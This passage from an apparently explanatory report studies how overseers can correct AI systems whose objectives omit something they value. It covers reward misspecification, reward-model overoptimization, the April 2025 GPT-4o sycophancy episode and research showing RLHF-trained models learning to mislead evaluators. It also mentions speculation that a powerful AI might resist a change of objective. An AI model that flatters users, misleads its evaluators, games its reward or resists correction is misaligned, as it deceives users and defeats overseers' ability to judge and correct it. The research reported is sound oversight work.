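Al-Najjar and colleagues argue that the parties cannot describe the event as "odd-numbered", because they can refer only to features and the numbering means nothing in their language. The parties might still arrange to report what has happened once they know it, as in Maskin's contract, so the model does not refute the irrelevance theorem.

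### Getting close with a finite description

An earlier result shows why such an event is hard to construct. In *Incomplete written contracts*, Anderlini and Felli (1994) treated a written contract as an algorithm and found that this restriction alone does not make contracts incomplete. Al-Najjar and colleagues explain that, under fairly general conditions, a finite contract can come as close as the parties like to the results of an ideal one, even if nobody could write out the ideal one in full.

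For example, suppose the quality of a delivery is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the buyer wants to pay only if it is at least one third. In binary, one third is 0.010101…, which never ends. A clause limited to ten binary digits could set the threshold at 341/1,024 instead, which would be wrong for about one delivery in 3,072. With 20 digits, it would be wrong for about one in three million.

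The result is general because the parties must be able to calculate what a contract is worth to them on average. In ordinary probability theory, if they can do this, a contract with finitely many steps can closely approximate the payments.

Al-Najjar and colleagues avoid this result by dropping the usual rule that the probabilities of separate events add up even when there are infinitely many events. In their model, an event's probability is its share of an infinite list of states. Each state therefore has probability zero, but all the states together have probability one. This breaks the rule, because infinitely many zeros add up to zero. Al-Najjar and colleagues also prove that the rule must fail in any model with an event like theirs. Under the rule, finite descriptions can approximate any event that the features would settle if the parties could list them all.

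That makes their model weak evidence that human values resist description, because nobody has shown that the situations people care about follow such unusual probabilities. But the approximation result sets no upper limit on how many features a good description must mention. Suppose each of 1,000 independent features is as likely to be present as absent, and an event occurs when an even number are present. Someone who checks 999 of them can predict the event no better than someone who checks none. The event has a finite description, but it is useless to anyone who only has time to check a few hundred features.

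### What carries over to an AI

An overseer who accepts or rejects an AI's outputs is much like the grandchildren with their cook. She need not describe what she wants, but she must see the result and know what it is worth to her. Unlike a buyer who can inspect one machine carefully, she may see only a small part of what the AI system does, and some effects may appear long after her approval.

Maskin's challenge also solves a different problem from the one an overseer usually has. It makes people reveal what they know and would rather hide, but an overseer may be honest and still not know what she is missing. If she undervalues a product because she has overlooked something good about it, she will turn down the offer at 8, and the procedure will treat her mistaken valuation as correct.

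An AI also cannot lose money as a trading partner can. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a worker has interests of his own, whereas an AI in principle has only the goal its designer gives it. Conflict arises when the stated objective differs from what the designer wants. Developers can lower the AI's score for a bad action, but this is not quite a fine, because its effect on later behaviour depends on what the system learns from it. Renegotiation is less of a problem during training, since a program can apply the penalty automatically. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a more powerful AI might resist a change of objective, so that its makers would in effect have to offer it something to give up the old one.

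Human contracts also rely on social norms and penalties outside their terms. A worker whose contract pays him only for moving boxes will still walk around a vase in his way, because he knows that if he broke it he might have to pay for it, lose his job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need to draw on social norms. Language models have since learned a great deal about these norms, but the worker has reasons to follow them as well as knowledge of them.

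The approximation result is the hardest to apply to AI, because a description that is accurate on average may be badly wrong about the outcome an AI selects. This is an inference from the economic models, not a theorem about AI. The ten-digit clause was wrong about only one delivery in 3,072 because every quality was equally likely. If the supplier instead chooses the quality, and higher quality costs more, he will deliver the lowest quality that the clause accepts, 341/1,024, which is just below one third, and the clause will be wrong about every delivery.

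This does the buyer almost no harm if slightly lower quality is only slightly less useful. If a part breaks whenever its quality is below one third, she loses everything, but she could have protected herself by setting the threshold at 342/1,024. A safety margin like this requires her to know which attribute to protect and whether too much or too little of it is dangerous, and she may know neither if the attribute is unnamed.

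Sometimes no margin will help. *Describability and Agency Problems* (Anderlini and Felli, 1993) gives an example in which an employer benefits only if a worker takes one exact action, which no finite clause can single out. Any clause that covers it also covers a range of similar actions, and the worker will choose whichever of them suits him best, so the employer does best to pay a flat wage and give up on the action she wanted.

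Small errors in a written contract can have large effects even when every payoff changes smoothly. Suppose that under the ideal contract two very different plans are each worth 5 to the worker. The first is worth 10 to his employer and the second is worth nothing to her, and he chooses the first. If the written contract makes the second plan worth 5.01 to him, he will switch and she will lose all 10. Anderlini and Felli say that such jumps are not unusual in standard models of this kind. An AI that compares thousands of plans has more chances to find one that a small error has made attractive.

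One response is to reward measurable success less strongly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), who argued that schools might do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to tie pay to test scores, because teachers might otherwise neglect goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A second response is to judge the result instead of describing the work. In another example from Anderlini and Felli, only one exact action produces a good outcome, and the parties lose almost nothing by basing pay on the outcome. The company that ordered the machine can do the same by inspecting it before paying. It then judges the machine the supplier actually chose to build, so the average accuracy of a written description no longer matters. But a supplier who knows what the company inspects can save money on the parts it doesn't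 inspect.

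## What can an overseer correct without naming what is missing?

A buyer who inspects a machine before paying can reject it without saying what is wrong with it, and Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem extends this to contracts that nobody could have written in advance. An overseer often has a harder job because her system is already running and may have changed a good deal by the time she looks. She can stop it or give it a new objective. Whether stopping it is enough depends on whether the attribute missing from the old objective needs to be protected or increased.

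The difference is easy to see in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the recommender gives up diversity and community well-being for revenue and engagement quality.

### How bad an omission can get

In the model, people are better off whenever one attribute rises and nothing else falls, but every rise uses up some of a limited resource. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The overseer names some of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step to score higher on those. If the system ever settles, every unnamed attribute will be at its minimum, as in the recommender.

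This need not be a disaster. The recommender's total falls only to about 14.1, because its attributes cannot go below zero. Under the theorem about unlimited losses, the system will eventually do worse than any result you pick, however bad, if even one unnamed attribute has a low enough floor. This holds if and only if, for any given standard, the possible states that are better than it all lie within limits. In other words, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. That tends to be true when each extra unit of an attribute brings less benefit than the last for the resources it uses.

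For example, suppose a town council tells a system to speed up traffic without mentioning the town's bank balance. People value the total of a speed score and the balance, and the balance plus the square of the speed score cannot exceed 100. With a speed of 1 and a balance of 99, the total is 100. If the town cannot borrow, the system stops at a speed of 10 and a balance of zero, for a total of 10. If the town can borrow 300, the system reaches a speed of 20 and the total falls to −280. The total keeps falling, without limit, as the amount the town can borrow increases.

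### What the remedies ask for

One of three remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the system hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in its score is then a gain for people, provided the objective weighs the named attributes against each other as people do. They acknowledge that this would be hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

Another remedy is to let the overseer update the objective. At regular intervals she looks at what has happened, then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the system off. This fails if the system is wasteful, because it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before her first check, so her only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which lowers unnamed attributes only to free up resources for named ones. They prove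 that such a system will make people better off for a while if the overseer names the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", meaning the benefit to people per unit of resource used. In the recommender, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so an attribute at 1 is seven times as sensitive as one at 7. Sensitivities change as the system works, so she has to keep updating which attributes she names. The system must also change the world slowly enough for her to keep up, and must not stop her from changing its objective.

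The third remedy combines the other two. At each interval the overseer names only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system trades one for the other while holding everything else constant. Repeating this leads to the best possible state.

Both remedies that involve updating require the overseer to name the attributes that matter most at that moment, which is difficult when there is one she cannot name.

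### Stopping in time

The figures in the next two examples are this report's own calculations from the recommender's formulas, with a floor of zero for every attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not give these figures.

Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. The designers name only revenue and engagement quality, and the system raises these two together while the other two fall together. The total climbs to 20 when all four reach 5, returns to 16 when revenue and engagement quality reach 7, and ends at 14.1. An overseer who stops the system at any point before they reach 7 leaves people better off than they were, and if she stops it at 5, no other objective could have done better. She can do this without naming diversity or well-being, as long as she notices when things stop improving.

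That is harder if the unnamed attributes fall one at a time. If the system used up all the well-being before reducing diversity, the total would peak at about 19.4, drop to 17.1 and recover slightly to 17.3 before its final decline. An overseer who saw the small recovery might take it as a reason to let the system continue.

### Raising what she cannot name

Now suppose revenue and well-being start at 1, while engagement quality and diversity start at 7. The total is again 16, but this time the overseer can name everything except well-being.

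| What happens to well-being | Final value of the other three | Final well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is free to reduce it | 5.8 each | 0 | 17.3 |
| The system holds it constant | 5.7 each | 1 | 18.2 |
| The overseer manages to name it | 5 each | 5 | 20 |

The system ends up at a total of 17.3 if nobody stops it. If it happened to balance the other three attributes first, and someone happened to stop it then, the result could be as good as holding well-being constant.

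An overseer cannot reach 20 by stopping the system or protecting well-being, because well-being has to rise from 1 to 5. An efficient system never raises an unnamed attribute, since that would use resources that could have increased its score. In this model, an overseer can therefore protect an unnamed attribute but not increase it.

The combined remedy fails at the same point. Suppose she first names revenue and engagement quality. They meet at 5, and the total rises to 18. Well-being is now the most sensitive attribute and diversity the least. If she could name both, they would also meet at 5 and the total would be 20. Since she can't, she can only keep rebalancing the other three, which never raises the total above 18.2.

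Real attributes are less independent than this. A café owner who asks for carpet because it looks warm will also get a quieter room, so an attribute nobody named can improve by luck.

The overseer in the model can also send only two kinds of message, an objective or an order to stop. She could do more if the system showed her options. From the same starting point, it might propose cutting diversity from 7 to 5 and raising well-being from 1 to 5, which uses no extra resources and brings the total to 18. She could approve this on sight without knowing why she liked it. A second proposal, to set revenue and engagement quality to 5 each, would then bring the total to 20. But the system in the model would never propose the first change, because that would lower its own score, so somebody has to make it try changes that its objective gives it no reason to try.

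### From stopping to naming

An overseer's responses differ in how much they reveal about what is missing. The table ranks six of them from least to most revealing, using the example of a café where the missing attribute is quiet.

| Feedback | What the overseer does | What a learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the refit halfway through | Leaving the room as it is now beats carrying on |
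| Veto | Rejects a plan before work starts | This plan is worse than the present room |
| Comparison | Prefers one plan to another | The preferred plan should score higher |
| Example | Points to a café that is just right | It should score at least as high as the others she could have chosen |
| Similarity judgement | Picks the two most alike of three cafés | The third differs in some way she notices |
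| Name | Asks for "quiet" | Which attribute to look for, if the learner knows the word |

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options. For instance, someone who switches a robot off has chosen for it to stay where it is rather than do what it was about to do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes ratings, corrections and descriptions in the same way.

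An example conveys more than a comparison because it shows a preference over more alternatives. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) notes that an example from a perfectly rational teacher implies a preference for it over every alternative. If there are 1,000 cafés to choose from, one example could convey as much as 999 comparisons, though a real customer will have visited only a few of the cafés.

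The order is not strict. A similarity judgement has only three possible answers, so it rules out far fewer possibilities than an example can. I have put it higher because it is evidence of which features she notices at all. An example of a perfect café has hundreds of features, and any of them might be what makes it perfect. Similarity judgements do not show whether she likes the features she notices, so the learner still needs comparisons.

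### Fitting a score to comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it. Their method runs three processes at once. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model learns from those choices how to score the behaviour, and the system is trained to raise that score.

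The reward model gives each clip a total score, and a formula turns two totals, R₁ and R₂, into the chance that a person prefers the first clip:

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and two points give 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit people's choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

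In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Nobody had to write a formula for a backflip. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons.

However, the researchers gave the feedback for the new behaviours themselves, and they could name what they wanted, such as a "backflip". The result shows that people can convey something they cannot define for a program, but not that they can convey something they cannot put into words. Words helped in the other experiments too, where contractors read a short description of each task before comparing clips. With a simulated four-legged robot, their choices worked better than comparisons generated from the task's true score, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

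The timing of the feedback also mattered. In one test, the researchers collected all the computer-generated comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had captured only part of the true score. If comparisons continue during training, an overseer can rate the long rallies lower once they appear. This is much like updating the objective at intervals, except that the overseer doesn't have to name what is missing.

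### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, because adding ten points to every score would leave all the predicted choices the same. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that even those differences are determined only between items connected by similar comparisons. An overseer who compares poems only with poems and letters only with letters may teach a system to recognise good examples of each without showing it whether she would give up a good poem for a good letter.

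Comparisons also fail to separate attributes that always vary together. If every quiet café she sees has a carpet, her choices could reflect a love of carpet rather than a love of quiet. A system that relied on those choices might carpet a room and then install a loud coffee grinder. Her reaction to a quiet room with a bare floor would show which she cares about, but only if someone thinks to show her one.

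A harder problem is that people do not attend to everything when they choose. Suppose the overseer picks the quieter of two designs 73% of the time. Quiet may be worth one point to her and have her full attention. It may be worth four points but get only a quarter of her attention because she is looking at pictures. Or she may not care about quiet and tend to pick the design on the left, which happened to be the quieter one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, comparisons cannot separate what people value from what they attend to and what they choose by default. Any set of scores can fit the data, given suitable defaults. More comparisons or a larger reward model will not solve this, so developers need a different kind of evidence, such as choices people made after someone drew their attention to the noise.

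The formula may also misdescribe how people judge, because it assumes that they add up how good each moment of a clip is. Two clips from a boat race have equal totals if neither boat scores, even if one boat is heading for the finish and the other is going round in circles. Most people would still prefer the first. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, who found that people's choices depend more on how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour than on its total reward.

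### When the learner lacks the attribute

A learner cannot give weight to an attribute it cannot represent. A program that describes each café only by its colours and number of seats must give the same score to two designs that differ only in how much they echo. The formula then predicts that the overseer will choose each design half the time, so even if she picks the quieter one in all of a thousand comparisons, the program can only treat her preference as noise.

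An AI may learn something false from a correction if it has no way to represent the reason for it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes down a robot's arm because she wants it to carry cups closer to the table. The robot's list of things she might care about does not include height above the table. An ordinary learning method assumes that one of the objectives it is considering must be right, so it will treat the push as evidence about something else, such as how far to keep from a laptop.

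Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate how well any of its possible objectives could explain the person's push. If even the best explanation is poor, the robot has evidence that something is missing from its list. It can then avoid drawing a confident conclusion from the push, though it does not learn what is missing. An overseer can therefore reveal that an attribute is missing without being able to name it.

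This warning becomes less reliable as learners become more flexible. An unusual push stands out to a program with two attributes because it can explain so few pushes, but a program with thousands may be able to explain almost any single push, so one caused by a missing attribute may look like slight clumsiness. Bobu and colleagues say that only much more human input could reveal the problem in that case, because the program may be able to explain each push separately but have no single objective that explains them all.

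Large neural networks build their own attributes from raw data instead of using a fixed list. But a network given only photographs of cafés may learn that hard floors are bad and still be unable to detect an echo.

### Teaching a missing attribute

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a robot that cannot explain a person's correction asks her to teach it a new attribute. To teach it about closeness to a laptop, for example, she starts with the robot's arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The robot assumes that the attribute weakens steadily as the arm moves, so it treats every earlier position as having more of the attribute than every later one. A movement with 31 recorded positions therefore provides 465 ordered pairs.

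Four movements from an expert teacher were enough to teach the robot simple attributes such as distance from the laptop. The robot had more trouble with a complicated attribute that involved passing between two objects. When one relevant attribute was missing, teaching that attribute separately led to objectives that worked better in new positions than those a neural network learned from complete demonstrations. Twelve people new to the method also taught usable attributes, although the pandemic meant they had to move a simulated arm on a screen with a cursor.

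So the robot can learn an attribute without a formula or a name, but the person has to know which attribute she is teaching. Bobu and colleagues assume that someone who has just corrected the robot knows what she was trying to correct, and in their study they told people what to teach. The method suits someone who knows what tact is but cannot define it. It suits the café regular less well, because she does not know what to vary until her friend mentions the echo.

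In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to help people who cannot break down what they care about into separate attributes. They showed people three robot movements at a time and asked which two were most alike. The learner then placed the two similar movements close together and the third farther away. Two movements might look quite different but belong together because both stay close to the table and away from the laptop.

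This method comes closest to teaching an unnamed attribute, because nobody has to isolate the attribute. It worked well with simulated people, who judged similarity by exactly four attributes. It also helped with real people, but much less. They found the movements hard to analyse on a screen, and some had trouble weighing one kind of similarity against another. Their answers may therefore have depended partly on which attributes they thought more important, which was supposed to be left for the later comparisons.

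### Letting the machine suggest the name

Newer work reverses the roles, so the robot names the attribute and the person responds. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks at how much each attribute varies across a person's demonstrations. If she always keeps a cup upright but carries it past a laptop at varying distances, either she doesn't care how close it gets to the laptop or she was too busy keeping the cup upright to show that she does. The robot can't tell which, so it says it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

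In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, only this explanation improved the learned objective on average, and the improvement was small, about 2% of the range of possible results. Asking for more demonstrations without an explanation made the objective slightly worse, and so did letting people watch the robot's mistakes first. People who saw that something was wrong evidently still did not know what to show the robot instead. Part of the explanation's benefit came from the robot, because after asking about the laptop, it could treat the new demonstrations as being about that.

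*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot chooses pairs of movements that differ in the neglected attribute and tells the person to focus on that attribute. In simulation, choosing better pairs alone improved results by 13% on average after five comparisons. In a study with another 12 people, choosing better pairs and naming the attribute each helped, and doing both helped more.

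In simulations with a single neglected attribute, naming it helped at first, but concentrating on it made the results worse as more answers came in. The answers taught the robot about that attribute but not how to balance it against the others. Some participants noticed this problem, and one was unsure how much priority to give the attribute the robot had named.

Neither study tests an unnamed attribute. The researchers told participants all the goals in advance, so the robot's words only reminded them of something they already knew. The robot also started with a list of attributes that might matter and could ask only about those.

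Even so, I think this is the most promising approach for an overseer who cannot name what is missing. Like Reilly and Doherty's students, she may recognise a description of what she values more easily than she can write one. A language model could suggest hundreds of names, including many that no robot's list would contain.

An overseer should not accept a name for what is missing just because it sounds right, since most of the feature names that Spangher and colleagues tested were plausible but inaccurate. She can test a name by comparing two designs that differ only in the feature it describes. If she doesn't care which one she gets, the name is probably wrong.

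### Recognising outcomes but not objectives

Everything so far assumes that the overseer can recognise a good outcome. Someone might object that she also needs to recognise a good objective, which is much harder. A person who can tell a happy community from a miserable one may not know which of two formulas would produce the happy one, and a reward model is even harder to read than a formula.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gives this objection some support. In a study of people choosing between reward functions, 64% of participants liked seeing only the functions least. Giving them a number that measured how well each function agreed with a ranking of actual behaviours helped. One participant said the behaviours alone contained all the necessary information, but going through them on paper would be hard and slow.

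The number helps because it replaces a judgement about objectives with judgements about outcomes. But if well-being is the same in all the outcomes that the recommender's overseer ranks, an objective that omits it will match her ranking as well as a complete one.

The overseer would do better to compare the results when a system pursues each objective hard. From the second starting point above, the complete objective leads to 5 for every attribute, while the incomplete one leads to about 5.8 for three of them and 0 for well-being. She can prefer the first result without reading either formula or having a word for well-being.

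Developers could run such trials in simulation or on a small scale before the system does anything irreversible. But the trial has to include the attribute and last long enough for it to change. A simulated café with no sound will not reveal an echo, and a week may be too short to show how a recommender affects a community.

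## When does an overseer fail to notice that something valued is being lost?

An overseer who cannot name what is missing has to rely on her own reaction to what the system does. That reaction can protect something valued only if five conditions hold: the loss is visible in whatever she looks at, she notices it in time, she can reverse it, it provokes a reaction even if she has never seen a case like it, and the system has not changed her judgement in a way that hides the loss.

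Suppose a hospital uses a system to schedule appointments, and waiting times fall partly because the system removes the spare minutes in which nurses used to calm frightened patients. The hospital's manager would object at once if she saw a nurse hurry a frightened patient out of the room, but her screen shows only waiting times.

Someone may also notice a loss quickly and still be unable to undo it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. In a very small number of them, people expressed regret after sending someone close to them a message that Claude had written. Some said that they regretted it instantly, or that "it wasn't me".

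An overseer can also see everything that happens and still not sense that something is being lost. For example, a company might offer a widow a chatbot that writes like her late husband, and she might find the first evening with it comforting. If the chatbot is keeping her from grieving, she and her friends may not notice, because none of them has experienced that before. Professional chick sexers needed years to learn to recognize the rare types, even with teachers who had seen them before.

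### Losses too gradual to see

An overseer can miss a gradual loss if she compares each version of an AI only with the one before. Suppose a company updates a chatbot every week, and each update makes it slightly less candid and worth 0.02 points less to her. Christiano and colleagues' formula converts a difference in score into the probability that someone prefers one version to another. By that formula, she would prefer the older of two consecutive versions 50.5% of the time, and would need about 40,000 comparisons to distinguish that from chance. After 100 weeks the chatbot has lost 2 points. She would prefer the original version to the current one 88% of the time, so 20 comparisons would usually be enough to detect the loss.

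An overseer can catch a gradual loss in a chatbot by keeping the original version and comparing new versions with it. This method doesn't work for a community that uses a recommender system, because nobody can preserve the community as it was before the system was introduced.

Sharma and colleagues found a gradual change by applying the same tests to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over value judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The share with a moderate or severe risk of this rose over several months but stayed below 10%. They could not tell why it rose, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. Nobody could have seen the trend by reading one conversation.

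### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

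Within days, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

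Before the release, OpenAI's own tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, so the testers had no failed test to point to. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

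OpenAI already had a word for what the testers were reacting to. Its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and employees had discussed the risk for some time, but nobody connected the testers' reaction to sycophancy before the release.

The episode shows that people can sense a fault that no test has measured. It is weaker evidence that such feelings are reliable, because OpenAI does not report how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. The AI newsletter Interconnects comments that odd models are common in development and that working out what is off about them can be very hard.

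### What an unexplained objection is worth

OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' unease about an update against good results from users. The users' approval was poor evidence about whether the update was sycophantic, because people tend to like flattery and a sycophantic update would probably have done well in the trial too. A result that is equally likely whether or not a fault is present shouldn't outweigh even a weak sign of the fault.

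It is still unclear how strong a sign the unease was. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault that no test measures, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Out of 2,000 updates, they would object to 60 faulty ones and 285 sound ones, so about 17% of their objections would be right. Cancelling every update that made a tester uneasy would be wasteful. But if a week's delay would be enough to find the fault, delaying is worthwhile whenever a faulty release would do more than about six times as much harm as the delay.

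An unexplained objection is therefore a good reason to pause and investigate, even when it doesn't justify giving up. The testers could spend the week marking the replies that bothered them, much as Heimer Carlson circled the important part of each chick picture. Colleagues could then look for what the marked replies have in common. A company could also record every unexplained objection and later check how many were right, to replace the invented percentages with real ones. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on qualitative signals even when its user trials look good.

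### Evaluators who became easier to convince

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that training a model on people's approval can make people worse at judging its output. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind Christiano and colleagues' backflipping robot. The study used two tasks with answers that the researchers could check. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to check it and could run tests on it. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

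Researchers trained two versions of a question-answering model, one with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which was a fairly good predictor of evaluators' verdicts. After training, evaluators approved of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct.

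| Training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. They spent just as long on the questions as before and slightly longer on the programs, so reduced effort does not explain the result.

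Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators were rushed, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how an expert with more time would do. But correctness was easy to name and the researchers could look up the right answers, whereas an overseer judging tact has no answer key she could use to find out that she is being misled.

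### A score that keeps rising

Reward models can go wrong even when the judgements behind them are perfectly consistent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimise a learned score before the results get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferred answer in each of 90,000 pairs, then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller models.

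The simplest way to do that is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. As n grows, the chosen answers drift further from what the language model would ordinarily write. A standard measure of this drift is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the true gain, as judged by the large model, closely follows this formula:

true gain = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects the early benefit and β how quickly errors offset it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true gain peaks when d is 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. It returns to zero when d is 4, which would take about 24 million. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for 60,000.

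Meanwhile the smaller model's score keeps rising, so an overseer who watched only that score would see steady improvement both before and after the peak.

More judgements move the peak further away, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They found, and proved for a simplified mathematical model, that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and that the amount of drift developers should allow grows with log M. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would double the allowable drift but raise the best achievable gain by only about 41%.

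In both studies the standard stayed fixed while the system optimised. People's standards may not.

### When flattery changes the judge

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot took some people's side and disapproved of what others had done. Those it sided with rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

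Across the experiments, people rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite. Either way, the conversation changed the judgement that an overseer would use to evaluate it. Someone who leaves surer that she was right will see the chatbot's agreement as good advice. Spizzirri's thought experiment describes an assistant whose users come to approve things they would once have refused. These results suggest that one conversation can begin such a change.

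Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary use. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were much lower where people had visibly acted against their own values, but this is unsurprising because the software often identified those cases by expressions of regret. Where people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, ratings stayed above average, and most of those people expressed no regret. The researchers also tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude and found that choosing its highest-scored answers did not make these risks much more or less common. The preferences users show in their ratings may therefore not carry over fully into training.

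### Slower steps and more evaluators

One possible safeguard is to change the system more slowly. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments this worked much like stopping training early. The true score for a given amount of drift was no better than without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Slower steps therefore give an overseer more time to notice a loss, which matters if her only remedy is to stop the system, but they also make each change harder to notice. OpenAI had tested its changes separately, and each had looked fine. Small steps are useful only if someone also compares the combined result with a version from well before the changes began.

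Another reply is to ask several people. A panel can correct mistakes that its members make independently, but Wen and colleagues' training made 71% to 90% of the evaluators worse, depending on the task. Suppose five people vote on a wrong answer, and each has the same independent chance of accepting it. If that chance is 41%, the average in the first row of the table before training, the majority accepts the answer 33% of the time. If it is 65%, the average after training, the majority accepts it 77% of the time, which is more often than a single evaluator would.

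A group is more useful if it keeps the minority's objections instead of outvoting them. Only some of OpenAI's testers felt that GPT-4o was off. One nurse on the hospital's panel might know what the spare minutes had been for, but four managers could outvote her.

### Critiques that supply the words

An AI could also write a critique of an output, which might help an uneasy tester put her concern into words. In April 2025, "It agrees with whatever the user says" might have been enough. But a fluent explanation can also lead someone to drop a sound objection.

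Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 people whether an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were correct. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Half the answers were wrong. The published figures imply the following acceptance rates:

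| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures are slightly more favourable to such explanations, since an argument in favour of an answer raised acceptance much more when the answer was correct. But only two-sided explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers. With 25 people in each group, these differences could easily shrink in a larger study.

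*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an earlier study of people checking facts, supports the same conclusion. Raters who saw an AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Showing raters only search results, or a debate, neither helped nor hurt, possibly because they ignored what they were shown. So presenting arguments on both sides may not always help.

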